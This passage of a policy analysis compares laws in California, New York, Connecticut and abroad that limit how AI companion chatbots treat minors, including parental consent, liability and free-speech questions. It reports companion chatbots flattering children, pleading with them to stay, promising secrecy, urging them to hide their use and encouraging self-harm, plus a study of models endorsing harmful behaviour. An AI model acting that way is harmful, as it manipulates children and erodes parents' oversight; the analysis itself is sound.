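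A romantic companion for a 13-year-old would probably not fit any of the three categories that a board can approve. Its maker might argue that it relieves loneliness, but a non-romantic companion could presumably do that at lower risk. The third category allows only a small increase in risk, and only to learn about a disorder or condition that the child has. HHS could still approve a study of it under the fourth category, but a panel of experts seems very unlikely to support that, even if both parents had signed.

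Research rules are strict partly because a study exposes a child to risk for other people's benefit. Parents accept much larger risks for a child's own enjoyment, as when they sign a form for football, and the law mostly lets them. So we can't conclude from the research rules that a parent should never accept a similar risk at home. The rules do seem relevant when a company tries two versions of a character on children to see which one keeps them engaged longer, since that experiment is for the company's benefit. The HHS rules don't cover such an experiment unless HHS conducts or supports it.

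The definition of minimal risk is also awkward for a technology spreading this fast. If most 13-year-olds had an AI companion, the risks of having one would become part of everyday life, and a board might classify them as minimal even though the product was no safer.

### What California leaves to parents

California's first law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect in January 2026 and sets protections for minors that don't depend on a parent's decision. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the user is talking to AI and remind them every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

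The disclosures may have little effect. *SB 1119* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that followed, quotes research finding that people who know a companion is artificial still respond to it emotionally.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. The law lets parents change some limits but not others. By default, a chatbot open to minors must not carry memories between conversations or send push notifications, and it must limit a minor to one hour per session and two hours a day. A parent with a linked account can change each of these settings and can block a child under 16 from using the chatbot. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place.

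Parents can't change the rules on how the chatbot behaves. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lists 14 things that an operator must take reasonable measures to prevent. Among other things, the chatbot must not:

- encourage self-harm, drinking or disordered eating;
- express or simulate romantic interest in the child;
- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion;
- claim to understand the child because of a special relationship;
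- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support;
- praise the child out of proportion to the context;
- discourage breaks, or ask for purchases to keep the relationship going;
- tell the child to hide their use of it.

The operator also may not sell what it learns from a child's conversations or use those conversations to target advertising. These rules cover much of what testers found in companion apps, including the pleas to stay and the promises of secrecy. The law requires "reasonable measures", so an operator doesn't automatically break it when a bad reply gets through.

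California protects children in dangerous homes better than the CHATBOT Act seems to. If a child is in imminent danger of suicide, the operator can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line, and it may notify the parent only if doing so doesn't risk serious harm to the child. But under another provision, which doesn't repeat this exception, the operator must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

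The law also seems to leave a six-month gap. It deletes SB 243's duties toward known minors, and California laws normally take effect on January 1, but most of the new duties don't begin until July 1, 2027. Until then, minors in California may have neither the old reminders nor the new limits, although the duty to respond to suicidal users will continue.

Operators will also need independent audits, with the first due by 2029 for chatbots already on the market. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, even though a company that small can have millions of young users. Character.AI would presumably have been exempt.

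### New York's twelve banned features

New York went further on October 28, 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that leaves parents no say in its limits. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bans 12 "unsafe" features for users under 18, starting on January 1, 2027. Several resemble California's list, such as encouraging secrecy or self-harm, but others reach deep into ordinary conversation. A chatbot may not give a minor:

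- any suggestion that it is human, alive or feels emotions;
- any suggestion that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure;
- replies framed as its own opinions;
- flattery;
- questions about the user's feelings that go beyond a direct response.

It also may not use anything personal that the user said in an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago. So a companion could not ask a ten-year-old how things went with Emma if she had mentioned Emma in an earlier session, even if her parents consented.

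The definition covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, which includes general assistants and probably most tutors. Chatbots for research or technical assistance are exempt only if they can't respond on any other topic, so a tutor that will chat about a student's weekend wouldn't be exempt. A talking cartoon of the student's own teacher, like the one in Goblins, might break two of the rules, by seeming to be a human character and by implying authority over the student. It is also unclear whether "I think your second paragraph is stronger" is an opinion or just feedback.

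Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit that studies data protection, similarly told the Associated Press that several of the law's categories are broad or undefined (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). She said this makes it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from banned behavior. The state attorney general can issue rules that clarify the categories. In the same article, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media calls the law the strongest of its kind in the country. His organization helped develop the bill, according to the New York State Senate's *AI Chatbot Ban for Minors Passes Internet & Technology Committee*.

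The age rule is the cleverest part of New York's law. Under COPPA, a general-audience operator benefits from not knowing which users are children. In New York, an operator may offer the features banned for minors only to users it has verified are adults, so it must give everyone else the restricted version. A user's word is enough to establish that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. The drawback is that adults who want a chatbot to remember their illness or divorce will have to prove their age.

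New York also voids any contract term that waives a company's liability under the law, or shifts it to someone else in exchange for access. A company therefore can't shift responsibility for a banned feature to a mother when she signs her son up. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on it.

### Connecticut's test of what a chatbot can do

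Connecticut enacted its law on May 27, 2026, according to Hunton's *Connecticut Signs Comprehensive AI Bill Into Law* (2026). A company may not offer an AI companion to anyone under 18 if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the companion "is capable of" certain harms, including encouraging self-harm, violence or disordered eating, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). IBTimes UK's *Connecticut Lawmakers Pass Landmark Bill Banning AI Sex Chatbots for Minors* adds that the list covers romantic and sexual interaction, and that the chatbot rules begin on January 1, 2027. The definition of a companion includes any AI that simulates human conversation.

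A capability test is very strict when applied to a language model. Suppose a company's tests show that its chatbot encourages disordered eating in one conversation out of 100,000. If minors have two million conversations with it each month, the company can expect about 20 such conversations. Because the company can foresee them, a literal reading of the test would bar it from offering the chatbot to minors. California would instead require the company to have taken reasonable measures to prevent them.

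Newsom had rejected a similar test in 2025. Hours after signing SB 243, he vetoed a bill that would have kept chatbots from minors unless companies could ensure that the chatbots wouldn't engage in sexual conversations or encourage self-harm, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026). He said the bill could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" for minors. Connecticut's courts may interpret "reasonably foreseeable" less strictly than Newsom read California's test. They will probably have to rule on its meaning, because families can sue over violations of the rules on minors' companions, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

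The other states have mostly taken a milder approach. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the laws passed by September 1, before the latest ones in California and New York. All 12 require companies to disclose that the user is talking to AI and to refer suicidal users to help. Ten also protect minors, generally by requiring companies to take reasonable measures against sexual content, emotional manipulation and designs that maximize engagement, and to provide tools for parents. In most of these ten states, these protections apply to users who the company knows, or has grounds to believe, are under 18. Colorado and Georgia also require companies to make a reasonable effort to estimate users' ages, though Georgia's duty depends on the risk of sexually explicit content.

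### Federal bills and other countries

Bills in Congress differ in the role they give parents. The CHATBOT Act would rely on their consent. The GUARD Act, which Senator Josh Hawley introduced in October 2025, would require age verification and ban AI companions for everyone under 18, even if a parent consents. A Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026. It and the CHATBOT Act will both lapse in early January unless Congress passes them first. Ambrose describes a third bill, the CHAT Act, which at first would have let minors use companions only if a parent registered the account. Its sponsor, Senator Jon Husted, replaced that rule in July with protective settings and a requirement for a parent's contact information.

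The child-safety package that the House passed in June would require chatbots to disclose that they are AI. It contains no language overriding state AI laws, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The Senate may add such language, which could override the limits in New York and Connecticut before a court has interpreted them.

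Australia regulates what chatbots discuss with minors through industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025. Since March 2026, companion chatbots have had to keep sexual and self-harm material from children and check ages where the risk is high. The codes target harmful content, so a character that is clingy but avoids such content could comply.

China's internet regulator published draft rules on "human-like" AI in December 2025. Under the draft, a company would need a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. The guardian could block particular characters, limit time and spending, and get alerts about risks. But the draft would ban emotional manipulation and content that encourages suicide even if a guardian consented.

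Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI that exploits a person's age to distort their behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. A parent's consent is no defense. To enforce the ban, a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the harm, which would be difficult with the evidence now available on children. In November 2025, the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, with access from 13 if a parent agrees.

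| Measure | Status | Main limit for minors | What a parent can decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | In force; minors' provisions due to be deleted | Disclosure, reminders, no sexual images | Nothing |
| California, SB 1119 | Most duties begin July 1, 2027 | 14 kinds of behavior to prevent; strict default settings | Memory, notifications, time limits, and access under 16 |
| New York | Begins January 1, 2027 | 12 banned features | Nothing |
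| Connecticut | Chatbot rules begin January 1, 2027 | No companion foreseeably capable of listed harms | Consent isn't among the ban's conditions |
| GUARD Act (US) | Passed a Senate committee in April 2026 | No AI companions under 18 | Nothing |
| Australia's codes | In force since March 2026 | No sexual or self-harm material | Nothing |
| China's rules | Draft published December 2025 | No manipulation or encouragement of suicide | Whether the child may use emotional companionship |
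| EU AI Act | Ban in force since February 2025 | No harmful exploitation of age | Nothing |
| European Parliament's proposal | Nonbinding resolution of November 2025 | No AI companions under 16 by default | Access from age 13 |

### Character.AI's ban and product liability

A company can also set a limit itself. In October 2025, after several families had sued it, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours a day, then closed the chats in late November. Parents couldn't make an exception for their own child.

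The ban was a bigger change than any US law then required, and it shows that a company can remove the riskiest part of its product within weeks. But it worked only as well as the company's age checks, and a company can drop its own policy at any time. The buyer of Character.AI's app might want teenagers as customers again. In New York, it would at least have to leave out the 12 features.

Product liability is a further limit, and it can apply even where no chatbot law does. The maker of a defective product can owe damages to the people it injures, and a design can be defective if a safer one was feasible. In the Garcia case, the judge allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to go ahead. A parent's consent gives a company little protection from such claims, because courts in many states refuse to enforce a waiver of a child's right to sue that a parent signed before the injury.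 But some courts do enforce these waivers, and a company can argue that a careless parent shares the blame.

Product liability is more flexible than legislation, because a jury can consider how a specific chatbot behaved with a specific child, while a statute has to use terms such as "flattery" that may not fit next year's products. But product liability works slowly and only after someone has been hurt. The family has to prove that the design caused the injury, which is especially hard after a suicide. Because the companies settled the Garcia case, no court decided what a safe design would have looked like.

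### What free-speech rulings allow

Courts could strike down any of the American laws under the First Amendment. The Supreme Court has been fairly tolerant of limits on sexual material. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), it let New York ban the sale of sexual magazines to minors. In June 2025, it upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify users' ages.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors. California had argued that the ban helped parents, who could still buy the games for their children. The majority answered that the law imposed the government's authority, subject only to a parent's veto. In April 2025, a federal judge struck down Ohio's requirement of parental consent for social media accounts. But the Fifth Circuit let Mississippi enforce a similar law during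 an appeal, and the Supreme Court left that order in place.

These rulings suggest that a consent requirement isn't constitutionally safer than a direct limit on chatbots. Requiring a 17-year-old to get her father's permission to use a general assistant restricts her access to much ordinary information. A law that only forbids the assistant to simulate romance with her still lets her ask it about contraception or the French Revolution. A ban on sexual role-play is probably the easiest limit to defend, since it resembles the law upheld in *Ginsberg*. New York's bans on opinions and flattery look much more vulnerable.

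A court might also decide that a chatbot's replies aren't protected speech at all. The California committee's analysis argues this at length, citing Justice Amy Coney Barrett's suggestion, in a 2024 case about social media, that technology can weaken the link between what a system does and any human's expression. It quotes the law professor Cass Sunstein, who sees no reason why an AI should have First Amendment rights when a toaster has none. The judge in the Garcia case was unwilling, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

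The committee isn't neutral on this question, because its chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, is a coauthor of SB 1119 and wrote the bill that Newsom vetoed. Sunstein himself adds that restricting an AI's speech may violate the rights of human beings. The committee also quotes an article by Eugene Volokh and two colleagues to show that AI programs have no self to express, but that article leans toward protecting what the programs write, largely because of users' rights to listen and to speak. The committee doubts that courts will hold that children's right to information covers text a machine generates to keep them engaged, but no authoritative ruling has settled the matter.

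More cases seem likely. Kandi Parsons, a lawyer quoted in *Newsom Signs Landmark California Children’s Online Safety Bills Into Law* (Parsons, 2026), expects several groups to challenge any stricter AI laws that come close to affecting free speech.

### Lost benefits and less safe alternatives

Ambrose objects that bans would cut young people off from support available at any hour, and cites an estimate that shortages of mental-health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. This objection is strong against the GUARD Act's total ban on companions, but weaker against laws that leave the chatbot available and limit how it behaves. California's law specifically allows chatbots to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying.

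Limits on behavior can still block useful products. Suppose a company wanted to offer a supervised therapy chatbot like Therabot to a depressed 16-year-old, with her parents' and doctor's approval. Research rules might allow a trial in the second category, since the chatbot could benefit her directly. California would let a chatbot treat her if it met federal rules for medical devices and health privacy. New York has no such exception. Chatbots there can't claim a professional relationship with a minor or draw on what she said about her health last week, so a therapy chatbot could hardly work. An exception for clinically tested and supervised products would allow them without also allowing ordinary companions.

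A study published in *Science* in March 2026 found that AI models endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than people did. A single flattering conversation made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict or repair it, yet they trusted the flattering models more. The California committee cites the study as a reason to limit flattery. Ambrose, apparently citing the same study, emphasizes that users prefer such models and argues that removing flattery would defeat the purpose of using them. The committee's reading seems better for children. Their enjoyment of flattery doesn't show that it's good for them, and the study suggests it isn't. But Ambrose is right that "flattery" is hard to define, and California's "disproportionate to the context" is easier to apply sensibly than New York's flat ban.

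Strict laws might also push teenagers toward worse products. Whether a ban backfires depends on how many of them switch and how much worse the alternatives are. Suppose mainstream companions seriously harm 20 of their 10,000 teenage users each year, and unregulated apps seriously harm 1% of theirs, five times that rate.

| Policy | What the teenagers do | Seriously harmed in a year |
|---|---|---|
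| No new law | 10,000 stay with mainstream companions | 20 |
| Total ban | 1,500 switch to unregulated apps, and 8,500 stop | 15 |
| Limits on behavior that halve the mainstream risk | 500 switch, and 9,500 stay | 14.5 |

These numbers are all invented, but they show what the argument depends on. The ban would do more harm than good if more than 2,000 teenagers, or one in five, switched. The limits on behavior do about as well as the ban and leave 9,500 teenagers with whatever benefits they were getting. The limits would do worse if many teenagers got bored with a chatbot without flattery or memory and left anyway. Nobody has measured how many would switch, but New York and Connecticut could provide the first evidence in 2027 if someone collects it.

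### Exemptions and what parents know

The companies these laws regulate have also tried to shape them. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are seeking wording that would exempt some of their key products. Early in 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed a California ballot measure on chatbots. They halted it after child-safety and civil society groups objected, and the advocacy group Children Now said it had "numerous loopholes". SB 1119 builds on that proposal.

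Some of the requested exemptions are reasonable. A chatbot that tracks parcels, for example, doesn't need a protocol for teenagers in crisis. The dispute is over general assistants. Ambrose argues that ChatGPT and Gemini aren't designed as companions, so laws about emotional attachment shouldn't cover them. The California committee replies that such systems talk in the first person, use emotional language and remember past chats, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said ChatGPT can "act like a friend". The committee is right. An exemption based on how a company markets its product would exclude most of the chatbots that children use from the law, as would CCIA's proposed change to the CHATBOT Act. It makes more sense to exempt products that can't hold a personal conversation, as New York does.

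Ambrose is probably right that parents should adjust many chatbot settings to their own child. A father may know that his daughter learns Spanish faster when the chatbot remembers her horse's name, and that she won't stay up all night with it. California lets him turn the memory on, but New York doesn't, and it's hard to see how New York's restriction benefits his daughter.

But parents' knowledge of their child is less relevant to other features. More than half the parents in the experiment by Kim and colleagues preferred the chatbot that made children feel closer to it, and few parents could predict how a year of such conversations would affect their child. Differences between children hardly matter for some of the banned behavior. For example, a 13-year-old's unusual maturity doesn't give his mother a reason to want a chatbot that tells him to hide his conversations with it from her.
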